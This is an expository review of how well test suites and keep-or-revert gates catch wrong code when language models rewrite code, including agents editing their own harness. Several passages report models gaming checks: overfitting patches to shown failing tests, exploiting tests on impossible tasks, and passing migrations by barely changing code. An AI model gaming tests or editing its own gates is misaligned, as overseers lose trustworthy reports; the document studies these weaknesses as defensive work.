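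*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision to keep or revert a change when an AI agent rewrites its own harness. The harness is the ordinary code that sends prompts to a language model, carries out its commands and records the results. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write 64 revisions of each of eight modules in mini-swe-agent, a small open-source coding agent.

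The requests came in pairs. One asked for a safe improvement, and the other asked for the mistake a programmer might make while attempting it:

- store and reuse the result of a function that depends only on its arguments, or of one that reads a clock, a counter or a file;
- shorten long output by keeping the beginning and end with a marker between them, or by keeping only the beginning;
- retry an operation that is safe to repeat, or one that has an extra effect each time;
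- merge two branches of code that are identical, or two that are nearly identical.

One of the resulting revisions read the clock only once, when the program loaded, so every later message had the same timestamp. Another checked for the agent's "finished" signal only after a command had failed, so a successful submission no longer ended the run.

Two people checked whether each revision did what the request asked. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Of the 512 revisions, 470 passed. Cheng and colleagues labelled each of these by its request, 217 as changing behaviour and 253 as preserving it.

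The researchers compared two fixed test suites for each module. The first was the repository's existing tests. The second came from a search in which a language model wrote complete suites for the unmodified module, and a program measured how many lines each suite ran and how many planted faults it caught. The model then saw which lines and faults the best suite so far had missed and wrote another suite, for up to 50 calls. The search kept the smallest of the highest-scoring suites.

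| Module's job | Behaviour-changing revisions | Rejected by repository tests | Rejected by optimised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's main loop | 17 | 52.9% | 58.8% |
| Run commands and capture output | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| Read the model's tool calls | 29 | 27.6% | 55.2% |
| Read actions written as text | 25 | 4.0% | 56.0% |
| Mark which prompt text to cache | 29 | 17.2% | 41.4% |
| Turn messages into plain text | 35 | 5.7% | 60.0% |
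| Call the model and track cost | 38 | 2.6% | 42.1% |
| Merge configuration settings | 19 | 57.9% | 94.7% |
| All eight | 217 | 25.3% | 59.9% |

The repository tests rejected none of the 253 behaviour-preserving revisions, and the optimised suites rejected ten (4.0%). According to Cheng and colleagues, the repository tests mostly check that a module does what it is meant to do. The optimised suites also check details that a planted fault would change, such as a separator, a default value or an error type.

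These results give some evidence on how well a mutation score predicts the detection of realistic mistakes, a question that theory leaves open. On a separate set of 129 Python modules, suites made by the same method caught between 92% and 98% of planted faults that the search had not used, depending on which model wrote the tests. On the eight agent modules, the optimised suites caught only 60% of the requested changes. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different code, but it suggests that a suite with a mutation score above 90% can miss a large share of plausible mistakes. Raising the score still seems worth the effort, since the optimised suites caught more than twice as many changes as the existing tests.

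The experiment doesn't measure how often GPT-5.4 changes behaviour by accident, because Cheng and colleagues asked for the changes. The two checkers threw out only three of the 256 revisions that were supposed to preserve behaviour, which hints that accidental changes are rare. But the requests for those revisions each described a narrow, safe edit, which is much easier than "make this faster". Also, the checkers' judgement is the only evidence of equivalence, and they may have missed some real changes. If so, a few of the ten "false" rejections were correct.

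### Why one miss rate is 22% and the other 75%

The repository tests missed 162 of the 217 requested changes, or 74.7%, while the exercise suites missed 21.7% of the accidental ones. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of changes involved. The six older models broke programs by accident, and some of their errors would have affected a large share of inputs. GPT-5.4 was instructed to make specific, believable mistakes, some of which affected only rare paths, such as dropping a field that other code reads only after an error.

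The suites also had different purposes. The tests in HumanEval, MBPP and APPS grade many different solutions to one small task, so they check the answer directly. The tests in the agent's repository help its developers avoid breaking it, and were not written with these edits in mind.

A less obvious reason is that the teams identified changes in behaviour differently. Dristi and Dwyer counted a rewrite as non-equivalent only if its output differed on a generated input. The exercise tests also check output, so every change in that count was of a type those tests could have caught. The count would not have included a missing log entry or a lost cache marker. Cheng and colleagues included such changes, which tests that check only returned values will miss however many inputs they cover.

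Neither figure carries over to other projects. Even with the same model and the same kinds of request, the repository tests caught 1 of 38 changes in one module and 18 of 25 in another. The 22% is more relevant to self-contained functions with their own tests, and the 75% to code that keeps state, handles errors and interacts with other systems. Getting a figure for a particular suite requires running it on changes to the code it tests.

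### Translations that fail only on some inputs

Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, studied the translation of parallel programs between CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics chips, and OpenMP, a standard that works on hardware from many makers. Three small models trained for this task translated the core computations of 16 scientific programs. Before translation, a tool made many variants of each program by adding comments, unused variables or code that never runs, partly so that the models could not just recall a published translation. The team then ran the originals and the translations on generated inputs.

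One of the programs simulates nerve cells that fire and then rest briefly. The tool had inserted some unused variables next to the line that counts down the resting time. The model removed that line along with the unused variables. The faulty translation still gave the right results on all three inputs that the program's developers had supplied.

| Cells per group | Groups | Time steps | Source of input | Translation correct? |
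|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | Developers | Yes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Developers | Yes |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50 | Developers | Yes |
| 10 | 128 | 1 | Fuzzer | No |
| 2,048 | 200 | 200 | Fuzzer | No |

The fault does not appear on the largest developer input, even though that input simulates 500,000 cells for 50 steps. The smaller fuzzed input, which simulates 1,280 cells for a single step, exposes it in the first cell. The program gives its cells random starting states, and the fault is visible only if some of them start in, or later enter, a resting period that affects the final output.

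Ludwig and colleagues describe six types of error that the compiler did not catch, and report that the developers' inputs exposed none of them. In one, the original program assigned columns of data to parallel threads, and the translation replaced the threads with a loop. The loop covered only 128 columns, the number of threads, but the data had 768, so the program never filled in the other 640. The same code would have been correct for data with 128 columns or fewer. In another, the translation merged two coordinates into one, so the program computed only the diagonal of a two-dimensional result.

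The experiment gives no miss rate to compare with the other two, because Ludwig and colleagues report how many translations compiled and how many were correct on every generated input, but not how many of the faulty ones had passed the developers' inputs. In several programs, including the nerve cell simulation, the original CUDA code also failed on some generated inputs, so not every failure in those programs is a translation error. The models had between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger ones may drop fewer lines. But a model told to remove redundancy could easily make much the same mistake, since it has to identify which lines do nothing.

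A submission can also pass every test because it barely changes the code. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) had eight models migrate whole repositories to a different set of tools or frameworks. In 30 runs across seven of the models, the submission migrated almost nothing and passed every behavioural test. The unchanged code behaved as before, so only a separate check of the implementation could reject these runs.

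### Bug fixes that pass their tests

There is much more data on bug fixes than on rewrites, most of it from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. The developers' fix serves as a reference. Researchers have mainly audited SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked for fairness.

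These audits are indirect evidence about rewrites, because a bug fix is supposed to change behaviour. But they measure how often code from a language model passes a project's tests and still behaves differently from a trusted version.

| Audit | Patches that passed | Failed a further check against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | 260 (29.6%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
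| Ma and colleagues | 425 | 134 (31.5%) |

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, had a language model write tests that one of the two patches would pass and the other fail. They found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches from three coding agents. They inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because the problem report did not make clear what the program should do. In a rewrite, the old code would show what the program should do in most of these cases, so a difference that was debatable here would count as a failure.

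Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point in a special mode wrongly produced an error about imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also let the program accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Some of these mistakes would have been easy to find. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed. A team that runs only the tests for the file it has rewritten risks missing the same kind of failure.

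*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and applied them to patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. A model first wrote new tests, then added more for relevant lines that the tests had not yet run. Next, it wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and further tests to reject them. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed before, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The initial new tests exposed a bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for the missed lines raised this only to 198, and tests written to reject the wrong patches raised it to 251.

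One of their examples is close to a rewrite. The task was to refactor how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The new method accepts only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion but still passed, because the only password in the test was already text. Those patches would have failed on a password stored as a number.

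Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Proof* that patches by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent model in the three audits, passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. A language model then tried to write a test that the reference patch would pass and the new patch would fail. After this check, 58.2% of the tasks still had a patch that passed. The drop is 26.8 percentage points, or 31.5% of the patches that had passed the original tests.

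Comparing this with the 29.6% from 2025 does not show that models have failed to improve. Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than the earlier agents, so its passing patches cover harder problems. The two teams also used different methods to look for behavioral differences, and a more capable searcher finds more of them. Wang and colleagues separated the patches in their sample that were wrong from those that were merely different, but Ma and colleagues did not do this for their 134 patches. Stronger models have come out since, and how often they accidentally change behavior in rewrites, as opposed to bug fixes, is still unknown.

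### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned, so correct patches that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the report. The reviewed tasks were selected because a model often failed them, so the rate of flaws across all 500 tasks is presumably lower, but the flawed tasks in the sample alone make up about 16% of the whole set.

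OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the flawed test suites reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that check too little. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a repair effort that revised 102 of the tasks, 75 of them because the tests required particular wording, types, ordering or edge-case behaviour that the task did not specify.

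False rejects should be rarer for rewrites than for SWE-bench tasks, where the tests accompanied one particular fix and the model has to guess what that fix looked like. A model that rewrites existing code can see the names and formats already in use, and the suite has to pass on the old code before anyone applies it to the new. Consistent with this, the repository tests in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues produced no false rejects in 253 revisions. False rejects are more likely when a test depends on the code's internals. For example, a test that calls a helper function by name will fail if a refactoring renames the helper, even if the change doesn't affect any outside caller.

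The risk of rejecting correct code also grows when someone strengthens a suite. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before counting rejected patches. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks, so it does not measure how many correct patches the tests would have rejected. Cheng and colleagues measured false rejections directly, at 4.0% for their optimised suites. Those suites caught 75 more of the 217 behaviour-changing revisions but rejected ten revisions labelled as safe.

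## What restoring the old code after a failed test does to the odds

A keep-or-revert policy guarantees that every version it keeps passes the suite, provided the starting code did. It guarantees nothing about inputs the suite doesn't test. The chance that a kept rewrite is wrong depends on how often the model makes mistakes, how many of them the suite misses, and how many tries the loop allows.

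### What the rule guarantees

Let T be the fixed suite and c₀ the starting code. Suppose that c₀ passes T and that T is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. Then every version the loop keeps passes T. The proof is by induction:

- The starting version c₀ passes T by assumption.
- Suppose the current version cₖ passes T, and the model proposes p. If p passes, it becomes cₖ₊₁, which therefore passes. If p fails, the loop restores cₖ, so cₖ₊₁ is cₖ and also passes.

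The result holds for any number of edits. Without the restore rule, the second step of the proof would be invalid, because a failing proposal could become the current version. The proof also requires T to stay the same, so it doesn't apply if the model can edit the tests.

The argument depends only on how p behaves on T, so the guarantee covers only the inputs in T. Making more edits doesn't extend it to other inputs.

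### How often a kept rewrite is wrong

Let w be the share of proposals that change behaviour and e the share that are equivalent, so w + e = 1. Let m be the suite's miss rate, the share of behaviour-changing proposals that pass, and r its false-reject rate, the share of equivalent proposals that fail. A proposal can pass in two ways. It is equivalent and passes with probability e(1 − r), or it changes behaviour and passes with probability wm. The share of kept rewrites that are wrong is therefore

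wm / (e(1 − r) + wm).

In the refactoring experiment by Dristi and Dwyer, 933 of 3,538 rewrites changed behaviour, and 202 of those 933 passed every test, so w is 26.4% and m is 21.65%. The experiment did not measure false rejects. If all 2,605 equivalent rewrites would have passed, then r is zero and the wrong share is 202/2,807, or 7.2%.

With one try per function, 5.7% of all functions end up silently changed. This is lower than 7.2% because the loop restores the old code for 731 functions, which stay correct but get no rewrite. If the loop instead tries again after each failure, some of those functions get a correct rewrite and some get a wrong one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance of ending with a correct answer after up to N independent tries. The matching formula for a wrong one, with s = e(1 − r) + wm as the chance that a proposal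 passes, is

(wm / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

| Policy | Correct rewrite | Silently changed | Old code stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rewrite | 73.6% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Restore, one try | 73.6% | 5.7% | 20.7% |
| Restore, up to two tries | 88.8% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| Restore, retry until a pass | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0% |

Dristi and Dwyer ran no retries, so the last two rows are calculated. Retrying until the tests pass would take 1/s tries on average, or 1.26.

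The retry rows assume, unrealistically, that every function is equally difficult for the model. At the opposite extreme, the model always fails on 26.4% of the functions and always succeeds on the rest. One try still leaves 5.7% of functions silently changed. But if the loop retries until something passes, every function the model can't rewrite correctly eventually receives a wrong rewrite that the suite misses, and 26.4% end up changed, the same share as with no tests. If the suite misses 21.65% of wrong rewrites for every function, the true figure for unlimited retries lies between 7.2% and 26.4%.

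For a function that the model cannot rewrite correctly, every acceptance is a false accept. If each attempt independently has a 21.65% chance of passing the suite, the chance of a false accept is 22% after one try, 52% after three, 70% after five and 91% after ten. If the suite instead misses every wrong version of some functions and catches every wrong version of others, extra tries make no difference and the average stays at 22%. Real suites probably fall between these two cases, since some functions have much better tests than others.

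### The resampling limit

Trying again until the tests pass became popular because it makes weak models look much stronger. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave one model up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. The share of problems with at least one passing solution rose from 15.9% to 56%. But the experiment used the same tests to select and score solutions, so it could not count wrong solutions that passed.

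Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the original tests in HumanEval and MBPP to accept or reject solutions, and much larger extended test suites to decide which accepted solutions were correct. They collected at least 200 solutions per task for each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect solution also converted each number to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

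Their main result is that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing solutions that are correct, however many attempts it gets. So a weak model with unlimited tries cannot match a single try from a stronger model whose accuracy is above that limit. Several of the weaker models they tested could not match one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the problem. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of passing solutions were correct.

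They also found that solutions accepted after many attempts are wrong more often because, although each attempt is independent, the tasks that remain after several failures are mostly hard ones. A simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's small language model, shows how quickly this happens. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution on each try, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. In the model, the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones.

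| Try | Chance of reaching this try | Correct solution accepted | Wrong solution accepted | Wrong share of acceptances on this try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

A solution accepted on the third try or later is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy under this model is to stop after two tries. If it does twice as much harm, one try is best, and above about five times as much, it is better not to try. In their data from actual samples, Stroebl and colleagues found that five or fewer attempts were best for all four language models when a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. The ratio of harm to good may well be high for a rewrite, because a correct one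 may gain only some speed, while a wrong one can damage a working system.

The analysis assumes that the extended tests identify every wrong solution and that the original tests never reject a correct one. It also concerns new code written from a description, with tests written by people. A model rewriting code has the old version to work from, so there are probably fewer tasks it can never get right. All of this affects how low the ceiling is, but a ceiling exists whenever some wrong code can pass.

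Later work supports the result. Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass, which is m in the formula above. On HumanEval, it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose with model strength on MBPP too. Those solutions came from the collection by Stroebl and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence, but a separate set of competition problems showed the same ordering for three models. A miss rate measured on an old model's mistakes is therefore likely to be too low for a new model's. This is compatible with the finding that passing code from stronger models is wrong less often, because stronger models produce much less wrong code. Suppose a weak model gets 90% of functions wrong and the suite misses 1.5% of those, while a strong model gets 13% wrong and the suite misses 31%. The wrong share of passing code is about 12% for the weak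 model and 4% for the strong one.

Similar evidence from mathematics suggests that late passes deserve less trust. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker gave a mix of passes and failures. Human experts then examined a sample of the passing answers and judged 28% wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight.

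### Failure messages can turn the suite into a target

So far, the arithmetic has treated each retry as a fresh attempt. Many loops instead show the model which tests failed, what the code returned and what the tests expected. This helps the model find real mistakes, but it also lets the model change the code until it returns those particular answers, which can raise the miss rate from one try to the next.

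*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in bug fixes. A language model wrote a test from each bug report, and a separate system used the same model to write a patch. If the patch failed the test, the model received the test and the failure output and could revise either the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. It usually revised the patch. The researchers then ran the developers' hidden tests.

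| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Passed after revision, with the test shown | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| Passed after revision, with only a pass/fail result shown | 14 | 8 (57.1%) |

One task was to display stored data as JSON, a common text format, on a web page. The generated test contained one simple value. The revised patch handled that value correctly but showed an empty-value marker for data that JSON cannot represent. The hidden test required that data to appear as plain text.

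The failure rate was almost three times as high after revision, but the messages may not be the main reason. Patches that needed revision were for harder problems, where wrong passes are more common anyway. Hiding the test and all the details barely lowered the rate, though with so few patches only a large effect would have shown up. The experiment is better evidence that late passes are unreliable than that detailed messages cause the unreliability.

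*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models passed deliberately impossible tasks by exploiting the tests. Feedback and repeated submissions raised the share from 33% to 38%.

Tests that an agent writes for itself can also miss mistakes. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that improves code and tests together. In most of its failures, the final code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's held-out tests. A mistake that the agent's tests didn't exercise could survive every round because it never produced a failure message.

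### Rerunning flaky tests until they pass

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing, a network or random numbers. If the suite contains a flaky test, the induction guarantee no longer holds, because a kept version has passed the suite at least once but may fail the next run even if the code hasn't changed.

A common response to a failed test is to rerun it and accept the code if any run passes. This avoids rejecting a good rewrite because of a slow network, but it also hides intermittent faults. For example, if a rewrite introduces a timing bug that makes one test fail in half of all runs, and the runs are independent, each rerun of that test has a 50% chance of passing despite the bug.

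| Runs | Accepted if any run passes | Accepted only if every run passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |

Five runs can therefore make the check much weaker or much stronger, depending on the rule for combining them. A majority vote can also weaken the check. A rewrite that fails 40% of runs will pass most of nine runs about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run. Iyengar proves that majority voting amplifies whichever result is more common for a given piece of code. Repeating a fully deterministic test adds nothing, because every run gives the same result.

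If a test fails 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the rewrite, requiring all five runs to pass rejects 23% of equivalent rewrites. Running the old code repeatedly before the loop starts can reduce these false rejections by measuring how flaky each test already is. If a test fails once in 20 runs on the old code and ten times in 20 on the new, the rewrite has probably introduced a fault, even though a rule that accepts any pass would have kept it.

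### Small changes that add up

A system may rewrite the same code many times, and each kept version becomes the starting point for the next edit. If each kept edit has an independent 7.2% chance of silently changing behaviour, the probability of at least one such change after n kept edits is 1 − (1 − 0.072)^n.

| Kept edits | Chance of at least one silent change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 31% |
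| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 78% |

To keep the risk below 5% over ten edits, each edit would need a risk of about 0.5% or less. If the model made mistakes as often as in the refactoring experiment, the suite could miss no more than about 1.4% of them, instead of 21.65%. These figures illustrate how risk accumulates and are not a forecast for a current model. The measured loops in the next section also differ in edit size and in how closely one edit depends on another.

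Later edits are unlikely to undo an earlier mistake. Each new rewrite starts from the altered code and is meant to preserve its behaviour, so a careful rewrite will reproduce the mistake. The fixed suite can't detect the mistake either, because the altered code has already passed it.

The choice of reference also matters when the tests allow a tolerance. Some systems compare each new version with the last kept version, not with the original. For exact comparisons on a fixed set of inputs, this makes no difference, because every kept version gives the same answers as the original on those inputs. But suppose the loop accepts any result within 0.01 of the last kept version's, and each of ten edits raises the result by 0.009. All ten edits pass, but the final result is 0.09 higher than the original's. If the loop compared each version with the original, the second edit would fail, because it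 brings the total difference to 0.018.

Random testing against the last kept version has a similar weakness. Suppose each of ten edits changes the answer on a different 0.1% of inputs, and the system tests each edit on 100 fresh random inputs. If the system compares each edit with the previous version, each has about a 90% chance of passing, and the chance that all ten pass is 37%. If it compares each edit with the original instead, the share of inputs with different answers grows from 0.1% after the first edit to 1% after the tenth, and the chance that all ten pass is 0.4%. Both methods use the same number of test runs, but comparing with the original requires a copy of it that still works.

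### The case for restoring the old code

Restoring the old code after a failed test still makes sense despite these problems. In the refactoring experiment, it would have removed 731 of the 933 harmful rewrites without anyone having to diagnose them. The silent changes that remain would have been there without rollback too. The danger comes from treating a pass as proof that the rewrite is correct, or from allowing so many tries that a wrong version eventually passes.

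The rule also means that false rejects do relatively little harm. When a suite rejects a good rewrite, the old code keeps working, and the owner loses the effort spent on the attempt and the improvement it would have brought. Rejecting a good bug fix does more harm because the old code still has the bug. Iyengar examined a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per problem, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter threw out correct patches and there was no second attempt. A strict threshold helped only from about four attempts per problem. For a rewrite, a strict threshold can make sense even with one attempt, because the old code still works if the rewrite is rejected.

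Errors in the tests may well be mostly false rejects. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in the checks of a benchmark for reviving old software. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. One of the two gave full marks to a 134-line program that was supposed to simulate fluid flow but only evaluated formulas printed in the specification. In a keep-or-revert loop, the 24 defects would mostly have wasted attempts, while a defect like this one could have let such a program replace a working simulator.

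Cheap false rejects make it practical to use a stricter suite. The formula for the wrong share can be rewritten as odds:

wrong : correct = (w / e) × m / (1 − r).

A stricter suite lowers the odds that a kept edit is harmful if it reduces the miss rate, m, by a larger proportion than the pass rate for equivalent rewrites, 1 − r. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues on an agent's own code, optimising the suites lowered the miss rate from 74.7% to 40.1% and raised the false-reject rate from zero to 4.0%. These changes cut the odds by 44% for any given mix of safe and harmful edits. A suite that halved the miss rate but also rejected half of all equivalent rewrites would leave the odds unchanged and require more attempts.

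The effect of a stricter check has to be measured directly, because results from a lenient one predict it poorly. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied checkers that score each answer and accept it if the score exceeds an adjustable threshold. They proved that two checkers can give identical accuracy at lenient thresholds and very different accuracy at strict ones. Their experiments used mathematics problems, but the proof doesn't depend on the subject.

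False rejects do more harm when a test rejects every correct rewrite of a function, perhaps because the test requires an internal detail that any useful rewrite would change. Then e(1 − r) is zero, and if the loop keeps trying, it can only accept a wrong version. Limiting the number of tries reduces this risk. In the model of easy and hard tasks fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, going from two tries to an unlimited number raises the share of tasks with a correct accepted solution by about 7 percentage points and the share with a wrong one by about 11.

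## Experiments on long runs of automatic keep-or-revert decisions

A keep-or-revert loop can make dozens of decisions without anyone reviewing them, and the small risk in each kept edit adds up. The best experiments on long runs come from self-improving agents. A language model edits an agent's code or instructions, a gate compares the old and new versions' scores on a set of tasks, and the loop keeps or discards the edit. The results show what happens when an automatic gate makes this kind of decision many times, but not how often code rewrites preserve behaviour, because these edits are meant to change it.

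### Fifteen edits judged on ten tasks

*TDAD* describes one short run in full. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edited a tool that shows coding agents which tests a change might break. It made one change per round, and the loop restored a saved snapshot if a unit test failed. If the tests passed, a small language model used the tool on ten SWE-bench tasks. The loop returned to the best version so far if the share of tasks solved had dropped, and kept the edit if the share was unchanged. The scoring script was read-only so the agent couldn't raise the score by editing it.

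The loop reverted 11 of the 15 edits. The share of tasks solved rose from 12% to 60%. Most of the gain came from the first edit, which cut the agent's instructions from 107 lines to 20 and raised the score to 50%. With the second kept edit, the agent solved one more task, and the last two kept edits tied the previous score.

Ten tasks are enough to detect a jump as large as the first. If the true success rate were still 12%, the model would solve five or more of ten tasks only 0.4% of the time. But a single run on ten tasks can't score 12%, because each task is worth ten percentage points. Solving three of 25 tasks would give 12%, so the starting figure probably comes from a different set, and some of the jump may be due to the ten tasks being easier.

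The step from 50% to 60% is one more task solved out of ten. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt. An edit that makes no difference would then beat the old version's score 41% of the time and tie with it 18% of the time, so a loop that keeps edits when scores tie would keep this one 59% of the time.

A later trial used 25 other tasks. The agent solved six without the tool and eight (32%) with it, compared with 60% on the ten tasks that had guided the loop. It solved four tasks only with the tool and two only without it. If the tool made no difference, each of those six tasks would be equally likely to be solved with or without it, and the agent would solve at least four of them with the tool 34% of the time.

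### Edits that were only lucky

In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) measured how many useless edits such a gate keeps over a longer run. Small Qwen2.5 models solved mostly school-level mathematics problems, and another language model proposed one change to their instructions per round. A greedy gate kept any edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems every round. An audit then checked each kept edit on 120 fresh problems.

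ZayxShawn compared the greedy gate with a statistical one that works like a series of bets. The old and new versions answer the same problems, and only those that exactly one version gets right count. The gate starts with one unit of money and bets half its money on the new version for each of these problems. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate keeps the edit if the money reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the average amount of money can't rise above one unit. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the gate checks.

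| Real improvement available? | Model size (billion parameters) | Edits kept per run, greedy gate | Of these, no improvement in the audit | Edits kept per run, betting gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, one planted | 1.5 | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
| Yes, one planted | 3 | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| No large one | 0.5 | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No large one | 1.5 | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No large one | 3 | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

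In the first two rows, ZayxShawn had planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, and the betting gate kept only the edit that removed it. A simpler test with a fixed number of problems did equally well on these rows. In the last three rows, the models gave somewhat random answers, and the greedy gate kept edits that scored well by luck. The audit uses a finite sample, so it mislabels some edits, and each row averages only three or five runs.

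The useless edits did less damage than might be expected from their number. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, but the largest lost none. With the planted improvement, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained the same amount under every gate. The betting gate can also miss small gains. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, the gain was 14 points under the betting gate and 18 under the greedy gate.

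Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found less reason to prefer a strict gate. In their preregistered study, the stricter rules they tested did not beat the greedy rule over whole runs, and the runs did not reproduce the loss of accuracy that ZayxShawn had reported. One possible reason is that a version with a lucky score is hard to beat on the same problems, which makes a greedy gate stricter as the run goes on.

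The experiments confirmed that the loop's own score is misleading. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the proposed instructions were better than the ones they would replace. The loop's score for the final version exceeded that version's accuracy on 600 held-out problems by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused 16 problems, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256.

Useless edits matter more in a code rewrite than in these experiments. An instruction that does nothing does an agent little harm, but every kept rewrite could silently change the code's behaviour. If a loop kept a rewrite because timing noise looked like a speed gain, it would take that risk for no benefit.

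An edit can also raise the total score while breaking tasks, as when it fixes five and breaks three. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGE* that edits kept by a greedy gate broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already solve, depending on the model and the kind of task. Their own gate compares the versions task by task, can count a loss more heavily than a win, and limits the share of solved tasks an edit may break. It produced the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and task set, so the evidence on whether strict gates improve whole runs is mixed. A fixed suite for a rewrite avoids the problem of gains offsetting losses if every test must pass.

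### An error budget for a whole run

The betting gate limits the chance of keeping any one useless edit to 5%, so over 40 independent useless edits the chance of keeping at least one could be as high as 87%. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead limit the chance of error over the whole run, an idea they had proposed in a 2025 preprint. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, and their version accepts statistical evidence instead.

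The user chooses a total error budget, δ, and attempt number k may use δ/(k(k + 1)) of it. These shares add up to δ even if the run never ends. The chance that at least one error happens is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of ever keeping an edit that is no improvement is at most δ. With a budget of 5%, and ZayxShawn's rule of betting half the money each time, the gate becomes stricter as follows:

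| Attempt | Error allowed on this attempt | Total used so far | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 12 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | 14 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 19 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 4.88% | 26 |

Failed attempts also count against the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The loop has to freeze each candidate before drawing the data that will test it, and the agent must not be able to edit the gate.

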